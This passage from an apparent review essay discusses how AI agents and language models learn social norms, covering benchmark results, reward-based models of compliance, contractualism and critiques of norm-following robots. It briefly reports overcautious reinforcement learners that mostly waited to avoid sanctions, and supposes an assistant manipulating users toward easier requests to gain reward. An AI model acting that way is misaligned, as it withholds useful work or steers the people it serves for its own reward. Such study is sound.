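| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Best of four smaller open models | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty must have been finding the norm rather than following it. Opus 5's success rate fell only slightly in unfamiliar places, to 51.3%, so what it had learned wasn't specific to the café's layout.

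For the human figure, the researchers counted only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. If each person had a 40% chance of success, the best of four would succeed on about 87% of the norms. The figure therefore shows that people can solve most of the tasks, but typical people may do no better than the best models.

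The researchers also trained reinforcement learners that started with no knowledge of language or people. Each had a million steps to learn a single norm, and the better of two designs succeeded in 12.7% of tests. These agents mostly learned from sanctions to avoid acting. When violations and collisions carried no penalty, the other design had a perfect task score but usually broke the norm. With penalties, its task score fell to 10.7%, and it spent more than half of its steps waiting.

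This is a problem for the claim that learning from rewards alone is enough, at least for this kind of learner. But language models know a lot about cafés, queues and games as well as norms, so their advantage can't be attributed specifically to a notion of norms. Children in Heyes's account also have many resources that these agents lacked, including an interest in faces and voices and the ability to learn by watching others.

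Fine-tuning helped only to a limited extent. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it only to judge whether other agents' moves were violations raised its accuracy on that task from 53.4% to 79.9%, but it still failed every full test. Also training it to choose permitted actions raised its success rate on full tests from 0% to 13.7%, or seven of 51 tests (three per norm). The 17 test norms were variants of the training norms, such as a queue that bends the other way, so they were easier to learn than completely new kinds of norm would have been.

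### Learning from one's own mistakes

NormGym's models learned mainly from their own violations, whereas human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence. The models seem to lack normative understanding, because someone who sees a norm as applying to everyone should learn as much from seeing another person sanctioned as from being sanctioned themselves.

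However, the models received the two kinds of evidence in different forms. When the newcomer broke the norm, its instructions included a written statement of the violation, which stayed in its memory. When another agent broke the norm, the only sign was a red cross in the picture for that step. The memory listed where the other agents had been, but it included their sanctions only if the model had mentioned them in its own reasoning. Some of the difference may therefore come from what the models could remember.

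The written memory doesn't explain every failure. The models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Newcomers to the debating group copied habits indiscriminately, but GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to ignore habits in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which it had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents a habit unrelated to the norm, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never named the habit as the norm. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrasting results.

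| | Wynn and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A small newcomer, with GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Gemma 4 31B in the module | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Norms tested with habits | Rules about the wording or form of messages | Eight rules about movement, areas, doors or seats that the model had already mastered |
| Sanction | "No response." to a whole message | A red cross at the step where the violation occurs |
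| Who has the habit | Individual members | All the other agents |
| What counts as failure | Copying the habit | Breaking the norm or missing a goal |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a stronger model than the models in the debating modules, and it had a clearer signal. A red cross links a sanction to a single move, whereas a refused message has dozens of features that could have caused the refusal. Success was also more likely because the eight norms chosen were the ones the model had found easiest.

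The most important difference is that in NormGym, the researchers counted a newcomer as successful if it reached its goals in time without breaking the norm, even if it also copied the pauses. For the norms about movement, the task specified which door the newcomer should use, so copying the others' choice of door could have made it miss its own goal. High success rates therefore don't show that a model would leave out a harmless habit when nothing in the task discouraged copying it.

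The models' written beliefs suggest that the two studies agree more than their main results do. In NormGym, 43% of the rules in Opus 5's final beliefs were neither stated nor implied by the norm, even though this test included no deliberate distractions. After learning how a queue should bend, for example, Opus 5 added a required route to the exit and several areas to avoid. It still had the best success rate, because extra rules rarely matter when only violations and missed goals count as failures. Inferring extra rules misled GPT-5.6 Sol in one of the two cases where its performance fell. The norm forbade leaving by the bottom door, but the model interpreted the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way.

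Li and colleagues' results rule out the simplest explanation of the model's success, that it copies whatever everyone does, including following the norm. But they don't show that it can reliably separate norms from habits. To compare the studies directly, researchers would need to run the same models in both settings and count copied habits as well as violations. The comparison should include newer models, because results in both studies varied greatly from model to model.

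### Isolating the notion of a norm

Neither study tested what a notion of norms contributes by itself. NormGym's instructions told every language model that a social norm might apply, explained what the red cross meant, and asked the model to infer the norm. Most of the newcomers still failed, which is good evidence that expecting a norm isn't enough to find it. Because every model was told that a norm might apply, the results don't show whether the models would have done worse without being told.

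The debating experiments suggest that compliance doesn't always require an explicit notion of a norm. Direct Edit often produced acceptable messages by imitating a pattern, without any instruction about norms. But it ran on language models that had already learned about norms from text, so the concept may have influenced the messages even though the instructions didn't mention it. Wynn and colleagues' modules also added an editing step and a direct request to change the message, and any of these could have caused the improvement.

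A better test would give the same model the same memory and evidence under two sets of instructions, one mentioning a community norm and the other mentioning only that some actions lead to a red cross. If the model did equally well under both, mentioning the norm would add nothing to what the model had already learned about norms in training. Testing whether that earlier learning is necessary would require a model that had learned language and everyday facts from text that never discussed what people should do, and very little human writing is like that.

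## Is complying with a learned norm just another preference?

However a learner comes to recognise a norm, it still has to decide whether to comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents infer norms separately from desires, but the violation cost then affects their choices in the same way as a dislike would. This suggests an argument that complying with a norm is only another way of acting on a preference:

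1. The agent chooses whatever brings the highest total reward.
2. A norm affects the choice only by lowering the reward for violations.
3. Anything that changes the total reward is one of the agent's preferences.

The first premise is roughly true of these agents. When an obligation becomes active, the program replaces the ordinary reward with one for fulfilling the obligation, but the agent still maximises a reward. The second premise is true because the designers made it so. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left open why agents care about norms, partly because engineers can often design machines with a motivation to comply.

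The third premise is the doubtful one, because "preference" has two meanings. If it means any ranking that would explain the agent's choices, the premise is true by definition. If it means a desire, such as a taste for apples, the premise needs support, because a violation cost behaves differently. An agent that stops believing in the ban no longer expects that cost, but it still likes apples as much as before.

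### Penalties and limits

A norm could also affect choice by removing an option instead of making it less attractive. Suppose a norm forbids crossing a lawn, and the value of the shortcut varies from day to day. The table shows what an agent does under a penalty of 5 for crossing, a penalty of 9, and a limit that rules crossing out.

| Value of the shortcut | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 9 | Limit |
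|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Walks round | Walks round | Walks round |
| 8 | Crosses | Walks round | Walks round |
| 20 | Crosses | Crosses | Walks round |

A penalty has the same effect as a limit if it is greater than the most an agent could gain from any violation. If no shortcut is worth more than 8, a penalty of 9 is enough. But if a new building makes a shortcut worth 20, the designer has to raise the penalty, even though the norm hasn't changed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that norms are stable when the penalty for violating them is high enough. That threshold also depends on how much agents could gain from violations in that environment.

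A designer could choose an enormous penalty to be safe, but this would make an agent that is unsure about the norms too cautious. With a penalty of 1,000 and a 5% belief in a norm, the expected penalty for a possible violation is 50, which is more than any of the shortcuts is worth. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learners started with a 5% belief in each of 68 norms. If they had weighted penalties of that size by their beliefs, they would have avoided almost everything that any of the 68 might forbid.

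Limits have a similar problem. If every available action carries a small risk of a violation, a strict limit rules out all of them. The designer could allow a risk of up to 1%, but would then have to justify that number. A limit would also stop the agent from crossing the lawn to help someone who had collapsed on it, whereas a moderate penalty would not.

Even if a norm works as a limit on what an agent may do, complying with it could still be a preference, because the agent could rank every outcome without a violation above every outcome with one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes such a ranking, in which one value matters infinitely more than another, as one way to combine different values. It also describes keeping some values within a fixed range, which is a limit, while maximising the others.

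An absolute ranking does rule out an ordinary utility function, which gives each outcome a number and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of those numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem derives such a function from several assumptions, including that preferences vary continuously with probability. An agent that refuses even a one-in-a-billion risk of a violation, whatever it could gain, doesn't meet that assumption. Its compliance could still be a preference, but a finite penalty can't represent it.

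### What simple rewards can't express

Deadlines cause a different problem because the right reward depends on the past, as it does for Kasenberg and colleagues' machine that must not turn back. Suppose a farmer must pay the cleaner within thirty steps. When the time is up, two farmers are in the same position with the same number of apples, but one paid at step 12 and the other never paid.

The designer can solve this by adding a countdown to the state, though this increases the number of states. A thirty-step countdown, with one extra value for when no payment is due, turns each state into 31. A second duty with a twenty-step deadline raises this to 31 × 21 = 651. Alternatively, the reward can depend on the agent's whole history, as in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formula. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about keeping promises.

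Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied these limitations more generally in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind and wants to give Bob, a reward-maximising agent, a reward function that makes him do it. A Markov reward is an ordinary reward function, which takes no account of earlier states. The task can be a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a partial ranking of ways of behaving, or a partial ranking of courses of events. They prove that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

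One such task is to move around a grid always in the same direction, with any of the four directions allowed. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. A norm of equal treatment can have the same structure. Suppose a waiter robot meets two guests in turn and may offer coffee to both or to neither, but not to only one, and its state doesn't record what it did for the first guest. For both permitted policies to earn the highest reward, offering and not offering must be equally good with each guest. But then offering coffee to only one guest earns just as much, so the reward can't express the norm.

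Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise report that none does. They tested randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the failures are not confined to contrived examples. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markov reward can express certain kinds of task, including those with several objectives and those that involve attitudes to risk.

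Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even if no single reward function works in all of them. This matters when a system learns a norm in one place and applies it in another. Someone who wants the waiter to treat guests alike can give it the same instruction at every party, but may need a different reward function for each.

These results show that some norms are not terms in a simple reward function, but norms could still be preferences. Two of Alice's three types of task are rankings, so they are preferences in the broad sense. Anyone defending the argument could therefore replace simple rewards with a utility function over complete histories, which can express deadlines, promises and equal treatment. But such functions, like the reward functions that Rawat and Rust describe, can fit any behaviour, so in this broad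 sense everything people do is a preference, including complying with norms.

### Preferring to comply, and accepting a rule

Bicchieri's account is a more informative version of the claim that people comply with norms because they prefer to. Suppose two neighbours share a lawn. If both keep off it, each gets 3. If only one crosses, that neighbour gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both cross, each gets 1. Without a norm, each does better by crossing, whatever the other does.

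Now suppose each neighbour would lose 2 by crossing, but only while expecting the other to keep off. Crossing alone is then worth 2, less than the 3 from keeping off. If a neighbour expects the other to cross, the loss disappears, and crossing is still better, worth 1 rather than 0. Each neighbour now does best by doing what the other does. Bicchieri argues that social norms work this way, turning a conflict of interest into a coordination problem.

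A review of Bicchieri's *Norms in the Wild* distinguishes empirical expectations, which are about what others do, from normative expectations, which are about what others think is right. The violation cost in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model depends only on empirical expectations.

Some people comply with a norm even when others don't. In *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) argues that sincerely endorsing a norm means finding compliance rewarding in itself, and suggests measuring this by how little someone's compliance depends on outside rewards. A person who keeps off the lawn just as reliably when alone would score highly, though most people's motives are probably mixed.

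Describing compliance as "rewarding" fits the view that it is a preference, but on this account endorsing a norm also includes a motive to make others comply and to correct violators, including oneself. The violation cost covers only part of this because it applies only to the agent's own actions. An agent with a very high violation cost could still not mind when everyone else tramples the lawn.

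The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this critical attitude central to following a rule. EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* explains that Hart distinguished having an obligation under a rule from being obliged by a threat. Someone who hands money to a gunman is obliged to do so but has no obligation to. A reward-maximising agent would respond in the same way to a penalty of 5 for refusing the gunman and a penalty of 5 for breaking a rule. For Hart, people who accept a rule also use it as a standard for criticising those who break it, and they regard criticism of their own violations as justified.

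A defender of the preference view could add a preference for criticising violators, much as Vinitsky and colleagues rewarded their agents for punishing in line with the group. This could predict who objects and when, but it leaves out why they think objecting is justified. Someone who accepts the rule might let a violation pass, be glad to avoid the argument, and still think they should have spoken up, whereas someone who only enjoys scolding others would just miss some enjoyment.

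Hart's account has its own difficulty, because accepting a rule is also a psychological attitude. Critics object that some people's having this attitude doesn't explain why anyone is bound by the rule. Hart's distinction therefore describes what it is like to treat something as a norm better than it explains where the norm's authority comes from. It also shows what the simulated agents lack, since they can avoid and punish violations but never have to accept or reject a criticism.

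### The case against starting from preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as basic. They use "preferentist" for approaches to AI alignment that model people as maximising the satisfaction of their preferences and then try to make AI systems satisfy those preferences. In their view, people construct preferences from values, norms and other reasons, so a preference ranking is the result of a decision process.

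They suggest modelling this process in three stages: evaluate, commensurate and decide. A visitor at the lawn might first judge each route separately for speed, comfort and consideration for the gardener. The visitor then weighs these judgements against one another, if they can be compared, and chooses a route. A reward function fitted to that choice captures only the outcome of the weighing.

Language model training is a more practical example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that score well by those comparisons. Developers usually call the comparisons preferences, but they ask raters which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they personally enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that this method teaches models a standard, using the raters' choices as evidence of what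 the standard requires. The model learns the standard in the form of a reward, the same combination as in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents.

Tan Zhi-Xuan helped develop both accounts, and the 2024 paper describes rewards that depend on norms as only a partial solution. Such rewards can represent how a norm influences what someone wants, but they don't help anyone judge whether that influence is good. For example, if people have learned to want little for themselves because of an oppressive norm, a system that satisfies their preferences will give them little.

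A reward that varies with context can also give an assistant a bad incentive. If the assistant adds up its rewards across contexts, it has a reason to seek contexts where rewards are easy to get, for instance by persuading its user to ask for simpler things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should rank outcomes only within a context and have no preference between contexts, although they acknowledge that how to build this at scale is unclear.

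"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" mainly proposes that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. This is a strong argument against using an individual's preferences as the target. It is a weaker argument against the claim that complying with a norm is just another preference, because a system could follow a negotiated standard solely because it is rewarded for doing so. The people negotiating the standard would also presumably have preferences about it, so the standard itself might reflect preferences.

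### Rules as stored agreements

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) develop this possibility in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should act on principles they would agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement for every decision would take far too much time and information, so Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems use approximations that require less of both, including rules that store the results of earlier bargains.

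They define the ideal agreement mainly in terms of mutual benefit, which they measure by people's preferences or welfare. One formula for this, the Nash product, multiplies together each person's gain compared with having no agreement:

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N

Suppose a musician and a nurse who gets up early need to agree on when the noise in their building should stop. The table gives made-up gains for three possible rules.

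| Quiet from | Musician's gain | Nurse's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 p.m. | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 p.m. | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 11 p.m. | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Multiplying the gains favours 10 p.m., whereas adding them would leave 9 p.m. and 10 p.m. tied. Once the neighbours have agreed, a robot in the building can store "quiet from 10 p.m." as an explicit rule and follow it without calculating anyone's gains. The robot's program represents the norm separately from all preferences, but the musician's and the nurse's preferences explain why the norm requires quiet from 10 p.m.

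The connection matters when the rule stops serving its purpose. In Levine and colleagues' example, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours affected by a New Year's Eve party have been invited and have agreed to it. A police officer who didn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban. An AI system that knew about the agreement and understood the ban as a substitute for such agreements could make an exception.

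The system decides whether to follow a rule or simulate a negotiation by comparing each method's expected benefit with the effort it requires. Suppose following the rule takes 0.1 units of effort and simulating a negotiation takes 2, measured on the same scale as the Nash product. Simulating the negotiation is worthwhile only if the system expects it to raise the product by more than 1.9.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea by giving four language models 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In half the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules used little computation and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computation. When the models first chose between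 the two methods, the results were in between.

The experiment shows that prompts can make models trade accuracy against effort, but it doesn't test whether contractualism is right. The researchers used the contractualist ideal to decide which answers were correct, and their negotiation prompt asked models to find the solution with the greatest mutual benefit. Following the rule for its own sake would have counted as a mistake in the hard cases.

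This explanation of norms is the best case for reducing them to preferences, because it doesn't require everyone who complies to prefer the rule. A tenant who moves in later and would like to play the drums until midnight can recognise the quiet hours as a norm. The tenant's own preferences don't explain what the rule requires, though they may help explain why the tenant complies, for instance to avoid complaints.

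The reduction is still incomplete in two ways. Levine and colleagues count an agreement only if it is free from deception, manipulation and coercion, and this condition is itself a standard. A defender could say that people would prefer to bargain under that condition, but would then have to say which preferences count and under what conditions people formed them. Levine and colleagues also note that contractualists could look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, instead of defining the ideal by preferences.

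The other gap in contractualism is that many norms don't look like the result of any sensible bargain. Contractualism can explain why a community should drop such norms, but not why it has them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents, for example, came to believe in a rule against moving while facing east, which benefited nobody. In Abbink and colleagues' experiments, people punished one another into making contributions that left the whole group worse off.

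### Does a learned norm give any reason to comply?

A learner that has correctly identified a norm knows what a community expects, but the community may be wrong. Coggins and Steinert (2023), in *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, argue that researchers too often assume that following norms is good behaviour. They describe seven problems:

- Norms can be biased towards one group's customs.
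- Experts who choose a robot's norms may impose their own idea of what is good for people.
- Letting the majority choose may harm minorities.
- People may follow a norm that most of them privately dislike.
- People may keep following a norm out of habit after they have rejected it.
- A robot may continue to follow a norm that people have abandoned.
- Robots may themselves change norms for the worse.

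The fourth problem, pluralistic ignorance, is particularly relevant to learning from behaviour. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students disliked heavy drinking but wrongly thought their peers approved of it, so they joined in. A robot that watched these students would learn a norm many of them wanted to drop. If it then followed the norm, it would give them more false evidence that others supported it.

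This case also counts against treating a group's norm as the sum of its members' preferences. Bicchieri's account explains it better, because each student's preference for drinking lasts only while the student believes that the others expect it. The norm depends on mistaken beliefs, and it could disappear if the students told one another what they thought.

Norms can also change faster than a robot learns. People in much of Europe stopped shaking hands within weeks when COVID-19 spread, and a robot that held out its hand would have gone from polite to dangerous. Coggins and Steinert give the example of classifiers trained on children's stories, such as the one Al Nahian and colleagues used, because stories from ten or twenty years ago may contain outdated ideas about parenting. But a robot can also react too quickly. The first people to wear casual clothes in a formal office looked like norm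 violators, and nobody could be sure then that others would follow.

One reply is that even a flawed norm usually gives some reason to comply, because people plan around it and may feel insulted or alarmed when someone ignores it. Other reasons can outweigh this one, as they would if the norm required humiliating someone. Neither the learner's confidence in a norm nor its violation cost measures how strong the reason to comply is, because a learner may be 99% certain that a cruel norm exists, and the designer sets the violation cost.

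Several of Coggins and Steinert's examples also concern enforcement more than compliance. They imagine a receptionist robot that asks visitors to uncover their faces, which could offend some Muslim women, and a robot that refuses to respond to people who swear. A robot could speak politely without demanding that others do the same. That would avoid much of the paternalism, though not the problem of setting a bad example.

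Coggins and Steinert don't want researchers to give up on norm-compliant robots. They recommend updating a robot's norms over time, including marginalised groups in the design, and using focus groups to ask people whether they endorse a norm or follow it only because they think others expect them to. These discussions could uncover pluralistic ignorance that observation alone would miss. Designers would still have to decide what a robot should do when a community keeps following a norm that its members say they dislike.

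*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models what happens when AI assistants adapt too slowly. Each simulated person has an assistant that keeps an estimate of their values. People learn from their surroundings and influence one another, but their assistants also pull them towards these estimates, which reflect what they valued in the past. Meanwhile, the values that best suit the social environment drift or suddenly change.

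In the simplest case, with steady drift and no random variation or differences between neighbours, the equations imply that people's values lag behind the environment by

(*v* / *w*) × (1 + α / λ)

*v* is how far the environment shifts at each step, *w* is how quickly people learn from it, α is how strongly the assistant influences its user, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate. With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, the lag is 0.1 without an assistant. An influential but slow assistant (α = 0.2, λ = 0.05) raises the lag to 0.5. If the same assistant updates ten times as fast (λ = 0.5), the lag rises only to 0.14.

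Tomašev and colleagues conclude that fixed alignment risks locking people into outdated values, and that more adaptive alignment may be better. In their model, people use an assistant more when its estimate matches their current values, so they can keep trusting it while both their values and its estimate diverge from society's values.

The model supports the warning about outdated norms, but it assumes that at each moment some set of values suits the environment best, and that people do better the closer their own values are to it. Tomašev and colleagues say they don't mean this as an ethical claim, and that resisting social change can be morally necessary. An assistant that updates quickly would help its user abandon a harmful norm sooner, but also adopt a harmful new one.
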